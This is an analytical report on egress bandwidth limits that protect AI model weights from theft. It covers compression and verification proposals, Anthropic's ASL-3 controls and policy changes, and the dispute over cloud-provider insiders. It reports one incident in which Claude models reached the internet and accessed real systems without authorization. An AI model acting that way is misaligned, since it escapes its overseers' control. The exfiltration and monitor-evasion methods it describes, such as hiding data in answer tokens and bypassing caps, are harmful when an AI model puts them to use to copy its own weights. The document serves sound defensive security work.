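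GPT-4's estimated output of 150,000 tokens a second would be about 17 times the 50 GB cap with the compression from the chat logs. Even at 0.1 bits per token, it would slightly exceed the cap. Every row in the table far exceeds the 5 GB cap.

The table also leaves out the overhead of addressing and labeling each message, which can be larger than a heavily compressed answer. Greenblatt suggested sending ten tokens at a time for a batch of perhaps 128 requests, with one short ID for the whole batch. At 0.1 bits per token, the text in such a message takes up only 128 bits, while the headers of an ordinary internet packet take up at least 320. Developers would therefore probably need to write their own networking protocol.

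Greenblatt's most ambitious example was GPT-6, which did not exist in 2024. He guessed that its weights would take up 100 TB and imagined it writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, those 800 trillion tokens come to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1.4 bits per token, they come to 140 TB, so a cap large enough for the books would also let a thief take the whole model. Greenblatt chose the books as an obviously massive amount of text, but the monthly token total Google reported in October 2025 was larger. That total covers far more than one model's answers.

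A developer can keep some of a model's output in the inner data center, including most of its intermediate reasoning and, when the model drafts several answers and picks the best, the rejected drafts. Greenblatt also proposed keeping researchers' heaviest use of the model next to that data center.

To enforce the limit, Greenblatt would split the signal on the outgoing fiber cable and have several independent devices count the data, ideally built from different kinds of hardware so that one hidden flaw could not defeat them all. He would also use a cable too slow to carry the full weights in a short time. Greenblatt said he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed his post. He gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of being a relatively cheap way to force thieves to physically breach the data center. He gave about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and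 restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without such a strong guarantee.

### Objections to counting bytes

The most direct objection in the comments was about scale. A commenter imagined an intruder who leaked 128 bytes of a 0.64 TB model in every user session. The theft would take about 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but 5.5 months at a billion. Greenblatt replied that the proposal depended on total output being comparable to the size of the weights, and that he thought this reasonably likely for a company's most capable model.

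An aggregate cap would prevent this, but it would also limit how many sessions the developer can offer. A billion sessions a month of 500 tokens each would produce 2 TB of plain text a month, which would use up the 50 GB annual allowance in less than a day. The commenter's numbers are therefore better evidence that a developer couldn't serve a mass market under the cap than that the cap would fail to protect weights.

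Another commenter worried that employees might run large automated tests or download server logs for analysis. Greenblatt agreed that employees could account for much of the outgoing data, but he expected the total to be manageable if the company took precautions with very large logs.

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed that the developer use a small, secret language model to measure how predictable each outgoing message was, and block messages that did not read like normal language. Greenblatt considered this strictly worse than compression. He also pointed out that well-compressed text looks random, so a filter after compression would not work. The reply in the comments was that the filter could come before compression, if the developer could secure that point more easily than the whole data center.

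Greenblatt also acknowledged that an intruder might leave the weights where they are and run the model unmonitored on the developer's own machines. He thought this was probably much less bad than theft but could still cause huge problems. He also accepted that an intruder could shrink the weights before sending them, which makes any given cap less protective.

His fallback argument was that even if the outgoing data exceeded the size of the weights, intruders probably could not use most of it. They would have to generate huge amounts of fake traffic for a long time or tamper with answers to real users, who might notice a drop in quality. This was a plausible guess in 2024, but no measurement supported it.

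### Checking the answers as well as their size

In November 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimated how much data an intruder could hide in ordinary answers. Its method relies on the fact that a second computer with the same model, prompt and random seed should choose almost exactly the same tokens. Because of small rounding differences between runs, about 2 percent of tokens could reasonably have been different. If an intruder changes other tokens to hide data, the answer will contain tokens that the model would almost never have chosen.

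In the proposed system, a server logs every request, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then picks a random sample and works out which tokens the model could have produced at each position if run correctly. This takes less computing time than generating the answers again, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass. A position with only one acceptable token can't carry any hidden data, and one with two can carry at most one bit. The sum of these amounts is an upper limit on what an intruder can send, by any method, without producing a token that the check would flag.

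The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. With the largest model, an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the information capacity of the answers. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If a tenth of the data is enough for a useful copy, the theft would take about 20 days.

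The paper is inconsistent about how often its system would flag honest tokens. The abstract gives a rate below 0.01, or 1 percent, while the main text gives 0.01 percent. On a service that generates 150,000 tokens per second, the abstract's rate would allow up to 1,500 false alarms per second, and the main text's rate about 15. The paper suggests combining scores across many tokens before anyone investigates, but leaves the choice of method to each developer's security team.

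Random sampling reduces the number of messages that need checking. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, checking 460 random messages gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. But the intruder must not be able to predict which messages the system will check. The developer also has to trust the logs, the random seeds and the verification server, and to close off side channels such as the timing of messages. These conditions are hard to meet when an intruder already controls the machines that run the model.

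For these reasons, the paper recommends verification alongside egress limits and other defenses. It would also limit outgoing data from the verification server, which has to hold a copy of the weights. That server needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so a very low cap would not disrupt customers. The paper cites Anthropic, where one of its five authors works, as a company that uses egress limits, but it gives no figure.

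In principle, the two defenses could make RAND's numbers more workable. If an intruder can use only 0.5 percent of the outgoing data, a developer could send 10 TB a year and still limit theft to 50 GB. That would allow about 80,000 tokens a second in plain text, or half of GPT-4's estimated traffic in 2024. But the developer would rely on software to detect tampering, which RAND advises against at SL4.

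The results also come from much smaller models than the ones developers most want to protect. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, made the check slightly less effective. The researchers did not determine how much an intruder could gain by choosing prompts for which a larger number of tokens are equally acceptable. They thank one person for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, but they report no results from a commercial service.

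### Stricter limits for stronger models

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes different limits for different models. The most capable model would have the strictest limit and send only yes-or-no answers. A smaller "gateway" model, outside that limit, would write the full response for the user. In the experiments, the strong model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the small one was Claude Haiku 4.5.

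Haiku drafts an answer and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions do not need to leave the protected system, because a second copy of Haiku inside can work out what the first will ask. Only ten bits leave, however long the final answer is. A 50 GB annual cap would allow about 1,300 such exchanges a second, compared with fewer than one 500-token answer a second in plain text. Even the 5 GB cap would allow about 130.

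The benefit to the user is less certain. The researchers used eight sets of math, science and programming problems and looked at the ones that Opus could solve but Haiku initially could not. After asking Opus ten questions, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems in the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent in the harder sets. But Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions.

| Problem set | Solved with answers from Opus | Solved when Haiku answers itself |
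|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 23% | 19% |
| MATH geometry | 37% | 28% |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 38% | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8% | 6.5% |
| AIME (competition math) | 7% | 11% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, and on AIME the answers from Opus did not help at all. Opus was also given the correct solution while it answered, which would not be possible with a customer's new question. The paper warns that wrong answers from the strong model can mislead the smaller one. The paper includes no tests on open-ended work such as creative writing or advice. For now, the experiment is better evidence that the protocol uses little bandwidth than that it can replace direct access to the strong model.

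A less drastic option is to ask the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition math problems, this roughly halved the compressed size, and the briefer answers were about as accurate as the originals. The researchers did not measure whether the shorter explanations were as clear or as useful for learning.

The case for layered limits depends on more capable models being more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that layers might add nothing if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous. The gateway model would then need a strict limit too, and no model outside that limit would be good enough to write the answers.

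Both the ten-question method and Greenblatt's compression scheme depend on two copies of a model behaving identically on different machines. With arithmetic coding, a tiny difference in the predicted probabilities can make the rest of an answer unreadable. Earlier studies often missed this problem because they compressed and restored the text on the same computer. The 2026 paper suggests using matching hardware and software at both ends, or adding a few extra bits to correct small differences. For the ten-question method, the small model could also send its questions inward over a one-way connection, which would use none of the outgoing allowance. The paper still describes reliable operation across different machines as an open problem.

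The compression and verification results also cover only text. Without compression, a 1 MB image would use as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens and take more than ten minutes to send under the 50 GB cap.

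## Anthropic's ASL-3 egress controls since May 2025

Anthropic activated egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to May 22. The main account of the controls is Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers both sets of ASL-3 safeguards. These are deployment measures, which make it harder to get dangerous help from the model, and security measures, which make it harder to steal the weights.

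Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the new model needed ASL-3 protections, so it activated them as a precaution. It reserved the right to turn them off if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

### What Anthropic put in place

The security part of the report highlights four improvements among more than 100 new controls, listing egress bandwidth controls first. Anthropic considers many of its other controls standard practice among security-conscious organizations, but calls this one "a more unique, experimental control". It describes its egress controls as "preliminary" and says it will keep improving them.

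Anthropic describes limiting the rate of outbound network traffic and blocking suspicious traffic after detecting unusual bandwidth use. It does not mention a cap on total volume or a limit built into hardware, which writers also call egress limiting.

The one benefit Anthropic had already obtained was a better understanding of its own systems. A company that wants to cap outgoing traffic first has to find out what is leaving and why, because the cap could otherwise block a legitimate process that nobody had recorded. Anthropic calls the work a "forcing function" that made it understand and control how data flows out, and says this helped its detection and response. A security team can recognize a theft more easily when it knows what normal traffic looks like.

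Anthropic expected that its rate limits would "over time" become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone detected the theft, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Security systems could already block suspicious traffic, but only if they detected it before the thief finished. The summary above Crouse's article said the limit was a way to prevent anyone from stealing the entire weights, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

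Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights and other key assets on such networks. A company that lowers its egress limit in steps learns which work depends on outgoing data before it cuts the connection. In a shorter announcement on its website, Anthropic repeated the other two reasons but left out this one, and promised to "continue improving our egress controls".

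That promise is hard for outsiders to check because the report doesn't give the limits in place in May 2025 or a date by which they should be low enough.

### How slow the transfer would have to be

Under RAND's SL4 cap of 5 percent a year, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model, even if nobody noticed. Anthropic only aims to make theft take longer than the company needs to notice and stop it. Under this aim, the highest acceptable rate is the amount of data the thief needs divided by the time it takes to stop the theft.

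The table shows this calculation for a 1 TB model and for a useful copy a tenth of that size, the largest effective size that RAND advises developers to assume. The response times are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| Time to notice and stop the theft | Highest rate if the thief needs 1 TB | Highest rate if the thief needs 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.2 Gbit/s | 220 Mbit/s |
| 1 day | 93 Mbit/s | 9.3 Mbit/s |
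| 1 week | 13 Mbit/s | 1.3 Mbit/s |
| 30 days | 3.1 Mbit/s | 310 kbit/s |
| 1 year | 254 kbit/s | 25 kbit/s |

These rates allow much more customer traffic than RAND's cap, which is 12.7 kbit/s for a 1 TB model. Greenblatt's estimate of GPT-4's traffic in 2024, about 150,000 tokens a second, comes to 4.8 Mbit/s in plain text. A company that could reliably stop a theft within a day could carry that traffic under a limit of 9.3 Mbit/s. A preliminary limit on a commercial service is therefore easier to explain under Anthropic's aim than under RAND's figures.

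The disadvantage is that the limit depends on how quickly the company detects the copying. If detection takes 30 days, the acceptable rate for a 100 GB copy falls to 310 kbit/s, and GPT-4's estimated traffic would be 15 times that.

An intruder can also avoid unusual bandwidth use by adding a little data to normal traffic. An extra 5 percent on top of 4.8 Mbit/s would carry 100 GB in about 39 days. An alert that responds only to large jumps would probably miss this, so the company would need other ways to detect the intruder during those weeks.

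### How the limit works with other controls

Anthropic considered six routes of attack when it designed its ASL-3 security. Four are ways to get in: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins, and servers or services in the cloud. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access gains more. The egress limit applies to the sixth, exfiltration, which is the removal of the data. Several other controls reduce the number of attackers who reach that stage.

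Endpoint software control protects employees' devices by letting only approved programs run (allowlisting) and by monitoring the devices for signs of an attack. Anthropic says that together these measures block less sophisticated malware. They make it harder for an outsider to get in through an employee's laptop, but they don't restrict data leaving a server that the outsider has reached by another route.

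Access to the weights requires two-party control. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account would still need the second person's approval. Anthropic says these controls also give its security team less to watch, since fewer people have access at any moment.

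Anthropic also tightened its review of code changes, including changes to the code for its security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and specific teams are responsible for critical parts of the code. Anthropic presents this as a defense against attacks through the software supply chain. If the egress limit is set in the reviewed code, this could also protect the limit, because an intruder would have to get past the reviewers to raise it.

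Anthropic also collects security records centrally, uses automated alerts, and sets up decoys to expose intruders. It says that the egress controls and two-party control make it "more manageable" to monitor access to the weights. For example, a large outgoing transfer would be easier to recognize as suspicious if nobody had approved access to the weights at the time.

An intruder might break into a cloud server through an unknown flaw, in which case the controls on employees' devices would not help. The intruder might then gain enough privileges to read the weights without a formal request, bypassing two-party control. The egress limit would then be the main obstacle. It would slow the copying and give the monitoring system time to raise an alarm, unless the intruder had also gained control of the limit.

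An egress bandwidth limit works only if it covers every outbound connection, since one fast exempt connection would be enough to defeat it. Anthropic's next steps in 2025 included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", a reference to its controls in general.

Anthropic says that other companies running its models on their own systems must have equivalent security controls. It gives nine examples, including role-based access, audit logs and penetration testing, but not egress limits. These partners may still have such limits, but Anthropic does not state that it requires them.

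### Attackers in and out of scope

ASL-3 security should protect the weights against "most attackers", and Anthropic lists who that includes. Until May 2025 the list covered most employees. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a revision Anthropic called minor, took effect eight days before the announcement and changed a footnote to exclude more employees.

In the footnote to the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new footnote, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders by access, not skill, as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

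The table compares the new scope with RAND's SL3, which covers insiders and outside attackers with up to $1 million.

| Attacker | ASL-3 from May 2025 | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and organized cybercrime | In scope | In scope |
| Terrorist groups and corporate spies | In scope | In scope up to the stated resources |
| Insiders who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | In scope | In scope |
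| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Out of scope | In scope |
| State-backed attacks that use broad, untargeted methods | In scope | In scope up to the stated resources |
| State-backed attacks that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | Mostly left to SL4 and SL5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Out of scope | Mostly left to SL4 and SL5 |

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 treat outside attackers similarly, although Anthropic sorts attackers by type and RAND sorts them by resources. The levels differ most on insiders. In its SL3 rules, RAND assumes that an authorized researcher might be the thief. Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against such a person under ASL-3. Critics have disputed this choice and Anthropic's treatment of cloud providers' staff.

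Some controls still apply to attackers whom ASL-3 excludes. Two-party control is aimed at employees who can request access, and a rate limit would slow an authorized employee as much as an outsider if both used the same connection. Anthropic also expected the limit to work against an attacker who had already compromised its systems significantly. A state-backed group that targets the company would be among the attackers most likely to get that far, so the egress limit may be most useful against some of the excluded attackers.

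Anthropic said it left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because they would be impossible to stop. This reason would no longer hold for a model that could help a state build new weapons.

### The policy never required an egress limit

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) came closest to listing required security measures. Anthropic said that access to the weights should be indirect, through managed interfaces, and that requests must be limited for each set of login credentials. It also committed to controls that require more than one person's approval and to devices that run only allowed software. The list does not include a limit on total outgoing data.

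The limit on requests resembles RAND's limit on how fast each customer can use the model, because Anthropic based its list on RAND's forthcoming report and consulted the people writing it.

The 2023 policy also called for more protection against states than the later versions, which left out states that specifically target the company. It required ASL-3 security to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and to ensure that advanced attackers, such as states, could not steal the weights "without significant expense". An egress limit would have been a natural way to raise that expense.

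Anthropic described its 2023 list as a preview and promised that, once RAND's report came out, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented. In October 2024, five months after that report, Anthropic rewrote its policy and published a "non-binding" description of 17 security controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which were already in place.

The October 2024 plan includes early forms of three of the four improvements that Anthropic highlighted seven months later. It describes requiring several people to approve access to the weights, allowing only trusted software to run on employees' devices, and making review of production code mandatory. The plan also calls for monitoring access to the weights, but it doesn't include the fourth improvement, a limit on how fast data can leave. This fits Anthropic's later description of the egress limit as experimental, and suggests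 that the company chose or disclosed this control only after the rest of the plan had taken shape.

The policy in force by March 2025 no longer listed specific measures that ASL-3 had to include. Anthropic would have to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" by meeting four broad criteria: identifying the threats, following established security frameworks, planning audits, and documenting how the protections would work on partners' systems. Under the frameworks, it expected to use measures such as encryption, cloud security, and minimal access to the weights, but egress limits were not among them. Version 2.2 kept the criteria and also left out egress limits.

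One criterion refers to RAND's report but calls for alignment with existing guidance only "where appropriate". RAND's SL3 does not require a cap on total output either, so the reference did not make the egress limit a commitment.

The egress limit was thus one way Anthropic chose to meet a broader commitment. Anthropic could have replaced it in June 2025 with something equally effective and still kept to its policy. The May 2025 report includes an overview that matches Anthropic's measures to the ASL-3 criteria. The overview does not list egress limits by name, although they could fall under "network security", and Anthropic says the overview does not include every control.

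The one number in the security standard concerns staffing. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent. Readers could compare these figures and see that the company was just within its expected range, but they have no comparable pair of figures for outgoing data.

Under the broader commitment, if a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company would have to use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If these were inadequate, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of comparable or stronger models until the security was in place. One temporary measure suggested in the March 2025 policy was keeping the weights in a "single-purpose, isolated network", which would normally restrict outgoing data much more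 than a rate limit on a working service.

### What ASL-3 means since February 2026

Anthropic replaced this system in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, ASLs in the first version were the mitigations required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not implement them in time. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the term ASL only for protections that the company already maintains for existing models. Anthropic no longer uses ASLs to define what future models will need, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid.

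In the new policy, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It describes the deployment measures in some detail but sums up the security measures as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy does not mention egress limits, but it links to the May 2025 announcement, where Anthropic describes them, so a reader could reasonably count them among those controls.

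Even on that reading, Anthropic has not promised to keep this control. It says that "specifics may change" as long as its measures remain at least as robust. Because the bandwidth limit has no published figure, an outsider could not easily judge whether a new control was as robust.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the new policy requires, has similar wording. In it, Anthropic says that its protections will be at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026, though the specific tools may change. Anthropic "hopes and expects" that these protections will keep it highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that it met this standard before deploying a model that needed ASL-3. The same words now describe a goal, and Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future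 attackers.

The new policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could help create weapons far worse than past catastrophes or dramatically speed up AI research. SL4 includes RAND's hardware cap on outgoing data, so this recommendation could lead to a much stricter egress limit. Anthropic does not mention the cap, but the reference to SL4 is the closest the policy comes to a number for outgoing data.

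Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its plan for AI that can automate research includes ambitious security projects and close monitoring, but not SL4.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations. It will delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A similar commitment applies if all its relevant competitors have strong protections. In those situations, Anthropic might have to adopt a cap like RAND's if it followed its recommendations closely, but the words "roughly" and "likely" would let it choose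 something else.

For less dangerous models, the recommendations are less strict than ASL-3. At the capability level that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3, they call for precautions against "opportunistic" theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. Anthropic's plan for itself is stricter at this level because it includes the ASL-3 protections.

Later versions did not restore the old standard, according to the summaries on Anthropic's policy page. Versions 3.1 to 3.3, from April and May 2026, changed things such as the definition of the AI research threshold and the outside review of risk assessments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026 and still has an appendix on ASLs.

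### Where a change to the limit should appear

The 2026 policy introduced Risk Reports, where Anthropic can report changes to its security controls. It must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic says the reports will describe each model's security measures and their effectiveness. The company will keep to those descriptions or report any noteworthy change.

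This could make an egress limit a firmer commitment than it was in 2025. If Anthropic stated in a Risk Report that its weights could leave at no more than a certain rate, it would have to maintain that limit or disclose that it had changed it. A general reference to egress controls would create a much weaker obligation, because the company could raise the limit considerably without contradicting the description.

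Between Risk Reports, Anthropic may publish updates in system cards, which it releases with new models to describe their abilities, tests and safeguards. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, it must discuss how this affects the report's analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. This requirement concerns the new model's abilities and behavior, so it would not necessarily lead to an update on egress limits.

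Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version of a Risk Report. Its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in the company's governance, receive the full version. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

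An outside reviewer would see a nearly complete report and comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. If the report included the secret bandwidth limit, the reviewer could say whether it supported Anthropic's claims without revealing the figure to thieves. Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures, but this check would not examine whether controls such as the egress limit work.

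### From limited connections to isolated systems

In its updates to the Roadmap, Anthropic returns to the idea of air-gapped networks, which it cited in 2025 as a reason for egress controls. The policy describes the Roadmap's goals as public goals, not "hard commitments". One goal in early 2026 was to start "moonshot" security projects, and by April Anthropic had chosen two: a mock research environment with extreme security and a way to verify that a model's answers are genuine.

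In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its moonshot work on isolation from May 15 to September 30 to concentrate on improving security across the company. It also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase to get a better-informed view.

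By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had reported building a prototype of its main work under extreme security. It had also studied which systems would take longest to change before it could operate behind an air gap. It ran real workloads in the prototype, mainly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It did not build the physical security that a real version would need.

Anthropic had begun to add some of the necessary controls to its working systems, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". If those models serve customers, each environment would still need at least one managed connection, and a bandwidth limit on that connection could work much like RAND's SL4 cap. Anthropic did not say in its update whether it plans such a limit.

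The other moonshot project could make such a limit more effective. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It also began adding cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic to detect tampering. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless error.

This kind of check might catch an intruder who hides stolen data by changing the model's answers, as in the verification scheme researchers proposed in 2025. But Anthropic describes its aim as confidence in the integrity of its tokens, not as a defense against theft. A signature also cannot reveal tampering that happened before the system signed the tokens.

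The Roadmap's published updates and the summaries of its goals do not mention egress limits. The omission is weak evidence about the control itself, because Anthropic removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers. The main security goal, with a target date of July 1, 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas, so an announcement that Anthropic met the goal would not by itself show which improvements it completed.

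In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms to that goal. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centers and runs more of its software directly on physical servers. This could also make a hardware limit more practical, since a company that controls its own building and cables can decide how much data the cables can carry.

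## How outsiders have judged Anthropic's controls, and what remains undisclosed

Other companies own some of the buildings and cables through which Anthropic's weights could leave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, alongside Anthropic's own service, as places where customers can use Claude Opus 4.6. The main public dispute about Anthropic's security is over the staff of those cloud companies. The dispute bears on how much an egress limit can achieve on another company's machines, although nobody in it discusses such limits.

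### Can cloud staff reach the weights?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its models. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that this must include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because customers in many regions can use Claude, he inferred that its weights are in many of those companies' ordinary data centers.

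Habryka argued that a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers if a senior executive gave the order. The team could then copy the weights from a server's memory, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model. Habryka also cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, a way of running a model so that the machine's owner cannot read the model. Most of its measures were not yet standard practice in data centers, which he took as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not have them all.

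Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He complained that Anthropic was not doing something its policy promised, but he did not call its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said that the policy change of May 14, 2025 dealt with the concern. That change put out of scope any insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

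In May, one critic on LessWrong had already pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees the change covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. The timing also raised the possibility that Anthropic had not met the older, stricter standard when it found that its new model might need ASL-3. The critic accepted that there could be an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. No public information showed which explanation was right.

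Whether the change answers Habryka's criticism depends on who counts as an insider. He and the people he consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the relevant access. He estimated the exclusion would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people if the word also covered cloud companies' staff. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic read the term more broadly, citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

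The policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which many data center workers might have, while Karnofsky had in mind authorized access to the weights themselves. He said he did not know why the policy used the broader wording. On his reading, a technician who has physical access to a server but no permission to read the weights is still in scope, so Anthropic has to be well protected against that technician. His impression was that it is, though he said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

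Anthropic's employees had said both that the attack was out of scope and that the company was protected against people with physical access. Habryka doubted the second claim but had no inside information, and the discussion ended there.

In a related thread, one commenter asked Habryka to name the class of attack he had in mind and explain why existing defenses would fail. The commenter understood that the weights ran inside locked-down hardware environments, which received keys only when needed, in buildings designed to limit insider risk. The commenter added that a provider that could theoretically read a customer's data might still have enough other controls to stop its employees from doing so. Habryka answered that an executive could go to a server and tamper with the hardware, either to write the decrypted weights to storage or to read them as they passed between the memory and the processor.

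Another commenter on Habryka's post described Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that Amazon's staff cannot access customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper implied that data centers were not yet ready for such attackers.

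Habryka named an attack but did not show that it would get past the providers' guards, cameras and access logs. It was not his job to prove that the defenses fail, because the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on partners' systems. Anthropic's May 2025 report covered this in one row of a table.

The insider exclusion is a problem even if executives are honest. A comment quoted in the discussion of Habryka's post pointed out that criminals typically hack an insider and use that person's access. Organized crime is in scope under ASL-3, and Anthropic counted attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the supply chain threats it considered in 2025. If a criminal group takes over a cloud administrator's account, the group is in scope, but the administrator whose access it uses may not be.

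Habryka suggested fixing the policy by making an explicit exception for major cloud providers, using a different word for the people it excludes, or at least defining "insider". In February 2026, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without saying whether cloud staff count. It still listed corporate espionage among the threats in scope.

Anthropic was franker in its February report about why some attackers are out of scope. In 2025, it had said that it excluded the strongest outside attackers because the model would probably not make them much more dangerous. In the report, it said that defending against nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic also said that month that implementing the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible overall, which is compatible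 with the report only because the standard excludes those attackers.

### Who controls the network boundary

The attacks Habryka described would mostly bypass an egress limit. Someone inside the building could copy the weights to a disk and carry the disk out without adding any network traffic. Reading the memory with a probe does not require the server's network connection either.

He also mentioned that a provider could redirect the traffic used to set up a new server. Anthropic has to send a full copy of the weights to each new location, so any egress limit must exempt these transfers. If the provider could direct one of them to a machine of its choice and obtain the decryption key, it would receive the whole model through an approved route, and even a strict limit on data leaving the destination would not help. To prevent this, the sending system would have to release the key only after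 the receiving machine had proved cryptographically that it was genuine.

An ordinary cloud customer does not own the switches and cables its servers use. It usually sets a bandwidth limit through the provider's software, and the provider's equipment enforces it, so the limit cannot reliably restrain the provider itself. NCC Group's finding covers access to customers' data on a server, not the power to change network settings, so it does not resolve this problem.

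The arrangement helps against other thieves. An outsider who takes over a server that runs Claude can't raise the cap from that server alone, because the provider's network enforces it. The outsider would also have to attack the provider or steal an Anthropic account with permission to raise the cap. Requiring two people to approve changes to the cap would help protect against a stolen account.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third-party evaluation environment, and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The incidents show that Anthropic can depend on a network boundary that another organization has configured wrongly. They involved safety tests, not stolen weights, so they are not evidence that Anthropic's egress limit is weak.

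Anthropic expects cloud security to become harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second Risk Report. The company says its attack surface grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security is not equally mature. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes off other ways to copy Claude, such as training imitations on its answers. Every provider that serves a model has the same weights, so if one provider's egress limit is weaker than the others', a thief would do best to attack there.

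### Judgments of the limit itself

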